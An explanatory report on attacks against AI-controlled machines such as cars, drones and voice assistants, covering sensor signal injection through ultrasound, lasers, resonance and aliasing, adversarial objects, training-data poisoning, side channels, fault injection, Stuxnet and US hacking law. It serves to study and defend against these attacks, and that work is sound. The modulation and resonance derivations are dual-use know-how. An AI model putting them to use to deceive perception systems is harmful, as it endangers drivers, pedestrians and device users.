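# Attacks on AI-Controlled Systems Through Sensors, Data and Side Channels

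## How an AI-controlled system takes in the world, and where it can be attacked

An AI-controlled system is a machine whose physical actions depend on the output of a learned model, which is a program trained on data. Self-driving cars, delivery drones and many warehouse robots are examples. Such a machine gets information about its surroundings only through its sensors and data feeds, so someone who falsifies those can change what it does without breaking into its software. An *input attack* acts through what a system senses or receives as data, without running code on it. Two related kinds of attack target the electronics, either by picking up the traces they give off or by disturbing the values they hold.

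Research on these attacks is largely split between hardware engineers, who study the sensors, and machine-learning researchers, who study the models. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", covers weaknesses in sensor hardware. It leaves out altered objects that fool a model, because those exploit no flaw in the sensor. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on learned models and leaves attacks on the computers that run them to conventional cybersecurity. Either a sensor weakness or an attack on the model could make a car brake when nothing is in its way.

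The system could also be failing without being attacked. Engineers traditionally use *safety* for protection against random faults and *security* for protection against deliberate acts. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms* that the two often converge in machines that move, because a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure.

Several kinds of machine are at stake:

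- Cars steer, keep their distance and brake on the evidence of cameras, radar and sometimes LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light.
- Drones stay level with the help of motion sensors and usually find their way by satellite navigation.
- Industrial plants regulate pressure, temperature and flow from sensor readings, and wrong readings have contributed to factory explosions.
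- Medical devices such as cardiac implants decide whether to treat a patient from a measurement of the patient's body.
- Voice assistants treat sound from a microphone as a possible command, which may unlock a door or place an order.

Many implants and plant controllers follow fixed rules rather than a learned model. They are relevant here because they use the same sensing hardware as systems that have learned models, with the same weaknesses.

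### One braking decision, stage by stage

Automatic emergency braking is a good example because its task is narrow and ordinary cars have it. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes it as sensors and sub-systems that work together to detect an imminent crash and apply the brakes. In a standard finalized in 2024, NHTSA set a deadline of September 2029 for all passenger cars and light trucks to have it.

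Suppose a car with a camera, a radar and a neural network is travelling at 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps into the road 25 metres ahead. At that speed, the car will reach her in 1.8 seconds.

Light reflects off the pedestrian and enters the camera. The radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echo. In each sensor, a part called the transducer first converts the physical stimulus into an electrical signal. The camera's transducer is the grid of light-sensitive cells on its image chip, each of which produces a faint voltage when light hits it. The transducer has no way to check where the light came from, or whether light caused the voltage at all.

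That voltage is too weak and noisy to use, so an amplifier strengthens it and a filter removes frequencies that carry no useful information. Both work properly only when the signal stays within the strength and frequency range their designers planned for. Outside that range, they distort signals or let through what they should block, and many attacks on sensors exploit these failures.

The cleaned-up voltage then goes to the digitizer, or analog-to-digital converter, which measures it at regular intervals and outputs each measurement as a number. It does this whether the voltage came from the transducer or from another source, such as a wire that picked up a radio signal.

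Cryptography can protect a measurement only after it has been digitized. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, observe that modern cryptography has mostly solved secure communication between digital devices, but that nothing can authenticate the measurement or the analog connection that carries it. Putting the sensor, the digitizer and the processor on one chip does not help. A digital signature can show that an image came from a particular camera and was not altered on the way, but not whether a pedestrian was standing in the road.

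The perception model receives the image as an array of numbers and produces a list of objects, such as pedestrians, each with a position in the picture and a confidence score. It computes this list using its weights, a large set of stored numbers fixed during training. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the image and on three other conditions: nobody tampered with the training data, the memory still holds the right weights, and the scene resembles the ones in training.

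A single detection in one frame is a poor basis for an emergency stop, so the next stage tracks each object from frame to frame. It combines detections from the camera with distances from the radar to produce a state estimate, such as "pedestrian, 25 metres ahead, closing at 14 metres per second". In a self-driving car, this stage also works out the car's own position from satellite navigation (GNSS, which includes GPS), motion sensors and a stored map. Combining several sensors into one estimate is called sensor fusion. It assumes how large each sensor's errors usually are, and that the sensors will not all be wrong in the same way at once.

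The planner decides what the car should do based entirely on the state estimate, which is its only information about the road. The simplest measure of urgency is the time to collision, *t = d / v*, where *d* is the distance to the obstacle and *v* is the closing speed. Here *t* is 25 metres divided by 14 metres per second, or 1.8 seconds. If the planner orders full braking below 2 seconds (a threshold chosen for illustration; real systems use more elaborate rules), the car brakes. If the state estimate had put the pedestrian at 50 metres, *t* would have been 3.6 seconds and the planner would not have ordered braking.

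Last, the brake actuator receives an electronic command, treats it as coming from the planner, and applies the brakes. The car slows, the sensors measure a changed scene, and the chain runs again. This loop distinguishes the car from a program that only labels photographs. As Feng and colleagues point out, the physical dynamics can amplify a failure in perception, planning or control before anything corrects it.

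Other machines arrange the stages somewhat differently. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, compares cars, ground robots and drones. Cars need to know which lane they are in, so they rely heavily on maps and sensor fusion, and they predict how nearby road users will move. Drones depend on motion sensors to stabilize themselves quickly, and their innermost control loop may run 400 times a second, as it does in the PX4 autopilot. Some systems have no separate middle stages. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists *end-to-end* designs, in which a single model maps sensor inputs directly to control actions. These designs leave fewer intermediate results to check.

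### Five points of entry

An attacker can reach this chain in five places.

1. *Objects placed in the scene.* The attacker changes the world in front of the sensor, for example with a sticker on a road sign or an oddly shaped object on the roadside. The camera works correctly and delivers a faithful picture. The error arises in the perception model, which gives a wrong output for an input that someone has altered for that purpose, known as an adversarial example.

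2. *Signals aimed at a sensor.* Here the attacker sends light, sound or radio energy at the transducer, the wiring or the circuits behind it, so that the numbers leaving the digitizer no longer match the scene. Forged satellite-navigation signals and false laser echoes belong here too.

3. *False data in maps, feeds or training sets.* A wrong map enters at the state estimate, and a falsified data feed enters wherever the machine uses it. Corrupted training data enter long before the car drives anywhere, when the perception model acquires its weights. Feng and colleagues stress the resulting gap: the unsafe movement may happen far away, in time and place, from the original tampering.

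4. *Leakage from the hardware.* Chips draw power and emit radio waves in patterns that depend on what they are computing. An attacker who records these traces changes nothing in the car's behaviour, but may learn private data or details of the model that help to prepare another attack.

5. *Faults induced in the hardware.* The attacker disturbs a processor or memory physically or electrically, so that a stored value or a computation changes. If the value is one of the model's weights, the perception model can err on a perfectly honest image.

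Signal injection and fault injection can look alike because both may use electrical interference, but they differ in what the interference changes. A disturbance that shifts a sensor's reading is signal injection, and one that flips a bit in the memory holding the model is fault injection.

Machines can be attacked in more ways as they gain abilities. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems with physical bodies, says that attackers can manipulate the routes of a machine that plans its own path and its predictions of how others will move. With a robot arm or humanoid, they can also manipulate its physical interaction with people.

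### In-band and out-of-band signals

An attacker can aim two kinds of signal at a sensor. An *in-band* signal is the kind the sensor was designed to measure, such as audible sound at a voice microphone. An *out-of-band* signal is one the sensor responds to even though it was not designed to measure it. Xiao and colleagues divide out-of-band signals into those with the right kind of energy but outside the intended range, such as ultrasound at the same microphone, and those with a different kind of energy, such as sound that makes a motion sensor vibrate.

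Giechaskiel and Rasmussen use a thermometer to illustrate what counts as an out-of-band attack. Heating the thermometer with a flame changes the temperature it measures, so its reading is correct. An out-of-band attack makes the digitized value differ from the true temperature without changing that temperature. By the same reasoning, they class false LiDAR echoes and the overpowering of GPS signals as in-band, since these attacks use the channel through which the sensor or receiver normally works.

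The defence depends on whether the sensor has to detect the kind of signal the attacker uses. A manufacturer can try to make a microphone insensitive to ultrasound, because no user needs it to pick up ultrasound. But a LiDAR has to detect laser light of its own wavelength, so its designers must find another way to tell true echoes from false ones.

### Two meanings of "side channel"

In the strict sense, a side channel lets information out. NIST's glossary entry *side channel* describes how an attacker can infer a secret from a program's running time or memory use, or from physical effects such as power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. An older NIST entry, *Side-Channel Attack*, refers to information leaking from a physical cryptosystem, meaning a device that performs encryption.

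Some people use "side-channel attack" more loosely, for almost any indirect attack. The *Side-Channel Attack* entry in a spacecraft-focused catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organization, includes deliberately induced faults as well as passive leakage. Some earlier work on sensors went further and applied the term to stimulating a sensor with the wrong kind of physical energy. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen rejected that label as overloaded. They had good reason, since a defence against leakage, such as masking a chip's power use, does not stop a false signal from entering a microphone.

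From here on, *side channel* means only an unintended physical or timing trace that reveals what a device is computing. Sending signals into a sensor is called signal injection, and disturbing memory or computation is called fault injection.

### What the attacker wants and knows

Xiao and colleagues distinguish three goals for attacks on sensors and match each to a classic aim of computer security. *Denial* attacks availability by making a measurement unusable, usually by drowning it in noise. For radio and navigation signals, this is commonly called *jamming*. *Spoofing* attacks integrity by producing a false but plausible measurement. *Snooping* attacks confidentiality by recovering private information. NIST sorts attacks on learned models in much the same way and adds a form of denial in which the attacker's input makes the model use extra time or energy. Such a delay can matter in a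 braking system, where a correct answer may be useless if it comes a second late.

False measurements are harder to defend against than blinding, because a blinded camera's output shows that something is wrong. In the braking example, a *hiding attack* makes the system miss the real pedestrian, so the car drives on. An *appearing attack* makes the system detect a pedestrian who is not there, so the car stops in front of the traffic behind it.

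Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know beforehand. In a *white-box* attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers have this knowledge, and researchers assume it mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks assume some level of knowledge between these two. In a *transfer attack*, an attacker who lacks knowledge of the target trains or obtains a substitute model, prepares the attack on it, and uses the result against the real target.

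"White-box" has a different meaning in work on sensors. Xiao and colleagues use it for attacks that require details of the sensor, such as the frequency at which its moving parts resonate. An attack on a microphone can therefore be white-box even if the attacker knows nothing about the speech model that processes the sound. Most studies assume that the attacker can learn the sensor's details by examining an identical device in advance. During the attack, the attacker usually cannot read the victim's sensor and has to judge success from external signs, such as an indicator light or a change in the machine's behaviour.

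### Three levels of success

An attack can succeed at the level of the sensor, the model or the whole machine, and published claims of success include all three kinds.

At the sensor level, an attack succeeds when the digitized measurement is wrong or missing. Such attacks range from coarse disruption to the precise injection of a signal the attacker chose, and Giechaskiel and Rasmussen distinguish the two. At the model level, an attack succeeds when the learned model fails, for example by missing a pedestrian, mislabeling her, or answering too slowly. A researcher can show this with stored images on a desktop computer, without a car.

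Physical harm depends on whether an attack succeeds against the whole vehicle or machine. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level failure as behaviour that deviates from the system's functional or safety requirements, such as a collision or a needless emergency stop. Their literature search returned 9,748 papers, and after filtering by venue and relevance they built their taxonomy on 21 of them.

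An attack that succeeds at one level may fail at the next. A false distance in a single radar reading may disappear when the car combines, or fuses, the reading with camera data, and a pedestrian whom the model misses in one frame may reappear in the next, in time for the car to brake. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a disturbance as a real safety risk only if it survives fusion and the later stages and changes the vehicle's physical behaviour.

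## How these attacks differ from conventional malware

Malware is harmful software that has no effect until a computer runs it, so much of computer security consists of keeping unapproved code off machines and finding any that gets in. These defenses do not help against an input attack, because it does not require unapproved code. The car in the braking example can stop for a pedestrian who is not there while running only its manufacturer's software.

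Security specialists often describe a malware intrusion as a series of stages. Only the first two have a close counterpart in an input attack.

| Stage | Malware | Input attack |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Code arrives through a network, a USB stick or a supplier's update | The attacker places an object, aims a signal or supplies false data |
| Exploitation | A software flaw or a deceived user lets the code run | The sensor or the learned model turns the input into a wrong value |
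| Installation | The code writes itself into the machine's storage or memory | None |
| Persistence | The code often survives a restart and stays until someone removes it | The effect usually ends when the signal stops or the object goes; false maps and training data last longer |

The attackers also need different access. Someone who writes malware can be on another continent but needs a digital route to the machine, while someone who aims a laser at a car has to be within range of its sensors. Disconnecting a machine from the internet blocks many malware infections but doesn't stop a laser attack.

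Malware usually leaves evidence, such as files, changed settings and records of network traffic. A burst of sound or light aimed at a sensor may leave only a false value in the machine's log, where it looks like any other reading. An investigator who finds it could reasonably blame a faulty sensor. Altered objects are easier to trace, since a sticker stays on a road sign until someone removes it.

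### Why software checks do not catch a false reading

Four common protections examine the software on a machine. None of them compares a measurement with the world.

- *Code signing* lets a machine check that a program came from an approved source and that nobody has changed it since. It stops an attacker from installing a doctored update. A manufacturer can sign a model's weights in the same way, but if the training data were corrupt, the signature will still be valid, because the file is exactly the one the manufacturer approved.
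- *Secure boot* applies the same check each time the machine starts. Each piece of software verifies the next before handing over control. This makes it hard for malware to hide in the earliest software to run, but the check is over before the car meets its first road sign.
- *Malware scanning* looks for known malicious files or suspicious program behaviour. It remains useful on the laptops that engineers connect to vehicles and industrial controllers. An image of an altered sign contains no program to find.
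- *Software attestation* lets a remote server confirm what a device is running. The device sends a cryptographic fingerprint of its software, and the server compares it with the expected one. A changed program gives a different fingerprint, whereas a deceived machine gives the correct one.

These checks still matter for AI-controlled systems, because an attacker who can replace the braking software does not need to feed the camera false input. But the checks cannot show that the software's inputs are accurate.

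### Repairing a sensor or a model

After a malware attack, the owner can usually delete the malicious code and patch the flaw that let it in. A flaw in how a sensor physically works is harder to remove, as a 2017 US government alert illustrates.

In March 2017 ICS-CERT, the government team that then handled security problems in industrial equipment, warned about flaws in accelerometers, sensors that measure changes in motion. Researchers had used sound to vibrate the tiny moving parts inside them, causing false readings. The updated alert, CISA's *MEMS Accelerometer Hardware Design Flaws (Update A)* (2017), lists 20 sensor models from five manufacturers as possibly affected; four manufacturers had confirmed the flaws. In the worst case, an attacker could gain some control over a device that relies mainly on unchecked sensor data.

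The alert is laid out like a software advisory, with affected products, possible consequences and mitigations. It links to the manufacturers' guidance, including Bosch's instructions for handling, soldering and mounting its sensors, where a software advisory would normally link to a patch.

Analog Devices, one of the five, explained in its reply that sound bends the circuit board carrying the sensor, and that the bending grows with roughly the fourth power of the distance between the board's mounting points. Halving that distance would reduce the bending to about a sixteenth. The company also recommended stiffer boards, damping material, and trenches cut through the board to isolate a loudspeaker from the sensor. A manufacturer can make these changes in its next product but can hardly make them in products it has already sold.

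Analog Devices also disputed how much the experiments proved. The researchers had played sound very close to a test board at around 110 decibels, a level the company compared to the human pain threshold. The board's size and mounting may have worsened the vibration. This objection has some merit, but the company acknowledged that commercial handheld devices had responded to the sound too, and suggested that their mounting or housing might also be at fault.

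Whether the sensors were defective is debatable. Timothy Trippel, one of the researchers, called them "good hardware that does what it was designed to do" in the security news article *Sound Waves Used to Hack Common Data Sensors*. He wanted the chipmakers to warn their customers, who tend to trust sensor data automatically. InvenSense, one of the five chipmakers, advised customers to deal with deliberate acoustic interference in their own designs. A company that buys a sensor and builds it into a robot may therefore be the only one able to fix the problem, and it must first know that the problem exists.

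Software can sometimes help, and the researchers proposed two low-cost defences that manufacturers could add to a device's built-in software. But Sophos, a security company, noted that nobody could recall the billions of accelerometers already in use, and that a software fix reaches only devices that someone can find and update.

A learned model is easier to replace than a sensor, but harder to correct than an ordinary program. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) explains that anyone with the model can read its weights, but that it is not clear what they compute, individually or together. So the developer has to retrain the model, typically with examples of the attack, and then retest it on everything else it is supposed to recognize.

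### What limits attackers, and what scales

Physical access is a serious constraint on these attacks. An attacker using light needs a clear line to the sensor and has to keep the beam on it while the target moves. Sound and radio waves can go around or through some obstacles, but they weaken with distance. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen note that electromagnetic attacks can, in theory, have a longer range than acoustic or optical ones. Trippel said that attackers targeting accelerometers would need to be physically close and have some knowledge of how the device processes its sensor data. Timing also matters, because a false detection has no effect if it comes after the car has passed the junction.

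These constraints may explain why nobody had openly carried out an out-of-band attack outside a laboratory when Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote their 2019 survey. Several years later, Xiao and colleagues still cited doubts about how practical many of the demonstrated attacks are in real-world conditions.

Some malware copies itself from one computer to the next, but most input attacks do not spread. A car that misreads a doctored sign does not pass the error on to other cars, which can be affected only if they drive past the sign themselves.

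A pattern that fools one model may fool every vehicle that uses the same model, so an attacker can design it once and print many copies, although somebody still has to put them up. An attacker who can broadcast the signal may not need to be nearby. Calo and colleagues imagine an abusive former partner who buys a local television advertisement containing a sound that no person would recognize as meaningful. When the victim's television plays the advertisement, the sound causes her voice assistant to publish her location, without the attacker going near her home.

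Of these attacks, those through data feeds and training sets come closest to conventional malware in reach and persistence. Feng and colleagues describe a layer of cloud services and data that connects fleets of robots to shared models, maps and software updates. A false entry in a shared map can reach every car that downloads the map. Poisoned training data can put the same hidden error in every machine that receives the resulting model, and the error stays until someone replaces the model.

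### Stuxnet and other mixed cases

Stuxnet was malware aimed at Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriched uranium in centrifuges. It is often cited as an attack on sensor readings, and one version did falsify them. In the most detailed account, *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) analysed the code alongside the plant's design and found two attacks that used different methods.

The earlier one, a sample of which someone submitted to an online virus-checking service in 2007, raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Iran's centrifuges broke down often, so the plant had a protection system that isolated failing machines with valves and vented excess pressure. Stuxnet infected the controllers of this system, each of which managed up to 984 centrifuges, and placed its own code between the sensors and the legitimate control program. It then worked as follows:

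1. It waited for a specific combination of conditions in the plant and recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values.
2. It replayed those values in a loop, so the control program, its alarms and the operators' screens all received signs of normal operation.
3. It closed valves through which gas would have left the centrifuges, while more gas kept flowing in. The legitimate program went on running, but its commands no longer had any effect.

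Separate pressure controllers could still have opened the exhaust valves. Langner thinks, though he is not certain, that Stuxnet recalibrated the pressure sensors so that these controllers would treat any pressure as normal.

The later attack, from 2009, sped the centrifuges up from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. According to Langner, this attack suspended the legitimate program without replaying anything, although almost every publication on Stuxnet had reported a replay. The speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating, so any screen that displayed them would have shown the last normal values.

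The later version also spread in new ways and used stolen digital certificates to pose as legitimate driver software. Code signing failed to stop it because the stolen certificates produced genuine signatures. A description in the magazine Communications of the ACM combines the stolen certificates and the replay in a single sequence of events, but according to Langner's evidence, they belong to different versions.

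Stuxnet counts as malware here because all its effects depended on running code on the plant's controllers. In its replay attack, the sensors measured the pressure correctly and Stuxnet falsified the readings afterwards. A reliable check of the controllers' software could therefore have exposed Stuxnet, but it would not detect an attack that deceived the pressure sensors from outside. An independent measurement could help in both cases. Langner suggests that staff at Natanz could have heard the centrifuges change speed if they had taken off their ear protection. How much damage Stuxnet did is unclear, since outsiders don't know how many controllers it infected, and the plant's problems in 2009 could have had other causes.

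Some attacks combine malware with false inputs. Xiao and colleagues mention cases in which malware on the victim's device reads the sensor's output, so the attacker can see whether an injected signal is working. Malicious code can also arrive through an input. Tadayoshi Kohno, one of Calo's co-authors, took part in research that encoded an attack on a DNA sequencing machine in DNA. In Stanford CIS's *A legal question for the AI age*, Calo is quoted as regarding this as hacking in the sense familiar since the 1980s, despite the unusual route, and he contrasts it with compromising a system by tricking it.

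### Whether deceiving a machine is hacking in law

Calo and colleagues examine this question under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, passed in 1986. One relevant offence is accessing a protected computer without authorization, or beyond the authorization one has. The other is knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage to such a computer without authorization. Courts have read "protected computer" so broadly that a driverless car would very probably qualify.

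In the central example, the founder of a driverless-car company learns how to make a stop sign look like a speed-limit sign to a car's detector. He takes his own cars off the road and defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars fails to stop and collides with another vehicle, injuring someone.

A prosecutor could argue that the founder transmitted information from the sign to the car and endangered the public. If he had caused the same crash by altering the car's software, the CFAA would almost certainly apply. *United States v. Mitra* is a precedent for reading "transmission" broadly, since the court applied the CFAA to a man whose radio signal had interfered with a police dispatch and emergency-call system.

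The defence could reply that he bypassed no security measure, never entered the car's computer, and only used the camera for its intended purpose of detecting signs. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler had found a sequence of buttons that made a video poker machine declare him the winner. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but refused to apply the CFAA because the gambler had not bypassed any protection. The decision is unpublished and carries limited weight as precedent.

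Calo and colleagues conclude that the law is unclear about whether defacing a sign to fool an AI system counts as hacking. If it does, wearing makeup to avoid facial recognition at an airport might count too. If it does not, manufacturers may have less reason to make their systems resistant to deception. They recommend clarifying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, exempting research into the resilience of AI systems, and using consumer-protection law against companies whose products are too easy to trick.

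Whether the CFAA applies may also depend on the type of attack. The law defines damage as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A radio signal that corrupts a sensor's output fits that definition fairly well, and it is a transmission in the ordinary sense. A sticker on a sign fits less well, because the camera still records the altered sign accurately.

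Researchers who test commercial systems face the same uncertainty, since the Act contains no exception for research. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar et al., 2020) pointed to a split in how courts interpreted the Act. The Supreme Court resolved part of that split in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to search had not exceeded his authorized access, because people do so only when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The ruling makes it harder to describe a defaced sign as unauthorized access, but the case did not concern the offence of causing damage by transmission, which is the likelier charge. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA, but companies can still bring civil suits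 against researchers under the Act.

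## Injecting false signals into sensor hardware

Signal injection exploits a sensor's responses to signals it was not built to measure. Data sheets rarely list these responses. Xiao and colleagues call a signal *out-of-range* if it is the kind of energy the sensor is built to measure, but at a strength or frequency outside the intended range. They call it *cross-field* if it is a different kind of energy, such as laser light aimed at a microphone.

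The simplest out-of-range attack delivers so much energy that a sensor or amplifier saturates and its output stays at a fixed maximum. A bright laser blinds a camera this way. An amplifier overloaded by an oscillating signal can also cut off one side of the wave more than the other, which shifts the signal's average and makes the sensor report a false steady value.

Producing a chosen false reading is harder because the signals that enter a sensor most easily tend to have high frequencies, such as ultrasound and radio waves. Speech, temperature and the turning of a vehicle change much more slowly, and sensor electronics filter out most of what is faster. The attack therefore has to get a signal into the sensor and convert it to a lower frequency. Mechanical resonance and electromagnetic coupling accomplish the first step, and nonlinearity and aliasing accomplish the second. Giechaskiel and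 Rasmussen describe a circuit model that treats the steps separately, with one part for how the circuit picks up the signal and another for what digitization does to it.

### Nonlinearity: how ultrasound becomes speech

In an ideal microphone, the output voltage is proportional to the sound pressure *x*. A real microphone and its amplifier add small extra terms:

*y = a₁x + a₂x² + …*

For ordinary speech, the squared term is a slight distortion that nobody notices. To exploit it, the attacker uses amplitude modulation, the method of AM radio. A recorded command *m(t)* varies the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, of frequency *f*:

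*x(t) = [1 + m(t)] cos(2πft)*

All the energy in this signal lies close to the carrier frequency, so people cannot hear it. The term *a₁x* passes it on unchanged, and the microphone's filter removes it. The squared term behaves differently. Since cos²θ = ½(1 + cos 2θ),

*a₂x² = ½a₂ [1 + m(t)]² [1 + cos(4πft)]*

The filter removes the part at twice the carrier frequency. What remains is slow enough to pass:

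*a₂ [½ + m(t) + ½m(t)²]*

The middle term is the spoken command, the last term distorts it slightly, and the constant carries no sound. The speech model therefore receives a recording of a command that nobody in the room heard.

The constant term matters for sensors that measure steady quantities, because even an unmodulated tone, with *m(t)* = 0, leaves an offset of ½*a₂*. Researchers have used this effect, called rectification, to shift the readings of temperature sensors with radio signals.

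### Aliasing: how sampling turns a fast tone into a slow one

A digitizer with a sampling rate *fₛ* can represent only frequencies below half that rate. A faster tone of frequency *f* appears in the data at a false, lower frequency:

*fₐ = |f − k fₛ|*, where *k* is the whole number nearest to *f / fₛ*

A 2,003 Hz tone sampled 1,000 times a second appears as a 3 Hz tone, since *k* is 2 and |2,003 − 2,000| = 3. The tone completes 2.003 cycles between samples, so each sample falls slightly later in the cycle than the one before. The same effect can make a fast wheel seem to turn slowly on film.

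A tone at exactly 2,000 Hz would give the same value at every sample, which looks like a constant measurement. This is hard to maintain because sampling clocks drift. If the true sampling rate is 1,000.1 Hz instead of 1,000 Hz, the tone appears at 0.2 Hz, and the false reading changes sign every 2.5 seconds.

Aliasing happens when the signal is digitized, so a filter can prevent it only if it sits before the digitizer and removes enough of the fast signal. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) traces the signal path in a drone, where a digital filter follows the sampling stage. Such a filter can smooth out fast noise, but an aliased tone may pass through it because the tone may already be as slow as the drone's real movements.

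### Resonance in motion sensors

Most drones, phones and small robots use MEMS (microelectromechanical) motion sensors, which have moving parts etched into a chip. In an accelerometer, a tiny mass on springs shifts when the device speeds up or slows down. In a gyroscope, a mass vibrates continuously, and rotation deflects it sideways. The size of the deflection gives the rate of turn.

A mass on springs has a natural frequency at which small, well-timed pushes build up into a large movement, as they do with a child on a swing. Sound at that frequency supplies the pushes. *Siren Song* (2025), which applies such attacks to extended-reality headsets, writes the measured acceleration as the true one plus an acoustic part:

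*ŝ(t) = s(t) + A₀A₁ cos(2πFt + φ)*

*F* is the frequency of the sound, *φ* its timing, *A₁* its strength and *A₀* the factor by which it weakens on the way to the device. The added part oscillates far too fast to be real motion, but aliasing can make it appear slower, and an amplifier that clips unevenly can turn it into a constant offset.

### Electromagnetic coupling into wires and camera circuits

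Every wire acts as an antenna to some extent. It picks up a radio wave best when its length is about a quarter of the wavelength, so a 10 cm wire responds most strongly to waves about 40 cm long. The wave induces an unwanted voltage, which travels with the real signal into the amplifier and the digitizer. The moving parts of MEMS sensors seem not to pick up interference this way. Xiao and colleagues suppose that these parts, a few thousandths of a millimetre across, are too small to pick up ordinary radio waves.

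A camera can pick up interference in several places. In cameras with a CCD, an older type of image chip, attackers have injected signals into the wiring just before the digitizer. They can also target the link that carries the digitized image to the processor. A colour camera records only one colour at each light-sensitive cell, in a pattern that alternates from row to row, and sends each row as a packet of data. If interference destroys a packet, the processor matches the following values to the wrong colours, with green in place of red or blue, and a coloured stripe appears across the picture.

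### The founding experiments

In 2013 Denis Foo Kune and colleagues injected low-power radio signals into the sensing wires of cardiac implants. According to Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, the resulting false heartbeat signals could make a device withhold pacing or deliver a defibrillation shock.

Two years later Son, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, brought down a drone with sound. They first played pure tones from an ordinary loudspeaker 10 cm above 15 models of MEMS gyroscope. Seven resonated, some at audible frequencies. The other eight may also be vulnerable, because the tests covered a limited range of frequencies in steps that could have skipped a narrow resonance.

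The team then built two drones, each with a different gyroscope vulnerable to sound, and fixed a small Bluetooth speaker 10 cm from the sensor. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its software used the raw gyroscope data without checking them, so the motor commands swung between their upper and lower limits. The other drone kept flying normally because sound disturbed its gyroscope only about the vertical axis, which determines heading, and a magnetometer also measured heading.

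Son and colleagues also estimated that the attack could work from 37.58 metres away. Sound loses about 20 log₁₀(*d*) decibels between one metre and *d* metres from its source, so a specialized loudspeaker producing 140 decibels at one metre would deliver 108.5 decibels at that distance. Their measurements suggested that this would be enough to disturb the vulnerable drone. They did not test the attack at that range, and the calculation leaves out wind and the difficulty of aiming at a moving drone.

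WALNUT (2017), the accelerometer research behind the US government alert, went beyond disrupting sensors to controlling their output. It used a loudspeaker close to the sensor, and its demonstrations included a toy car. *Siren Song* summarizes WALNUT's two methods: *output biasing*, which exploits aliasing in the digitizer, and *output control*, which exploits an amplifier that turns the resonance into a constant false measurement.

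DolphinAttack, from the same year, used modulated ultrasound to give voice assistants commands people nearby could not hear. The original attack worked within about two metres, and a later study by some of the same researchers extended this to about 20. Every microphone is nonlinear to some degree, so the attacker does not need to know which microphone model the target uses.

LightCommands (2020) did the same with a laser. The laser's brightness varies with a recorded command. The light warms parts of the microphone, which makes them move, and the microphone converts the movement into a voltage. Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues, who developed the attack, reported a range of up to 110 metres. Xiao and colleagues understate it as up to 25 metres.

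Researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations. The voice attacks worked on commercial assistants, but the drones in the 2015 experiment were home-built.

### Why feedback rejects fast errors and follows slow ones

A drone's controller continually compares measured motion with desired motion and corrects the difference. Whether a false reading affects the drone's flight depends largely on how fast the reading changes.

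Suppose an attack adds a constant 0.5 degrees per second to a gyroscope's reading. The machine calculates its heading by adding up the measured turns, so after a minute the heading is wrong by 0.5 × 60 = 30 degrees. An accelerometer error accumulates twice, first into speed and then into position. A constant error of 0.1 m/s² produces a position error of ½ × 0.1 × 10² = 5 metres in 10 seconds, and 180 metres in a minute. With a constant sensor error, the heading error grows in proportion to time and the position error in proportion to time squared, both without limit. This is slower than exponential growth, which is how Xiao and colleagues describe it.

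A false gyroscope reading that swings between +0.5 and −0.5 degrees per second five times a second pushes the calculated heading one way for a tenth of a second and back again for the next tenth. The error never exceeds 0.5 / (π × 5), or about 0.03 degrees. The drone's inertia also limits the effect, because its body cannot follow such quick changes in motor speed. According to Xiao and colleagues, flight controllers are immune to most oscillations above about 5 Hz that acoustic attacks cause in gyroscopes. The drone in the 2015 experiment fell anyway because the false readings were large enough to drive its motors to their limits.

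With a slow error, the controller's correction causes the harm. For example, if a gyroscope reads 0.5 degrees per second too high, a controller meant to hold a camera still will turn it in the negative direction until the reading is zero. The reading then stays at zero while the camera keeps turning at −0.5 degrees per second.

An independent measurement can reveal the false data. A magnetometer or satellite navigation can correct the heading, and gravity shows which way is down. *HEMA* (2025), which presents a platform for studying these attacks, describes a vehicle that uses a motion sensor to control its speed. Under acoustic attack, the vehicle jerks and strays from its course, even though its wheel-speed readings don't match the false data. The mismatch helps only if the vehicle's software acts on it. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, an attack on a motion sensor leads to a planning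 error only when that sensor dominates the combined estimate.

### Turning a drone's camera with sound

Recent experiments have used these slow errors against systems that contain learned models. Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorized mount that uses a gyroscope to hold the picture steady. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used sound to make the gimbal correct for motion that had not happened. The camera swung sideways, and the tracking software could switch from one person or vehicle to another.

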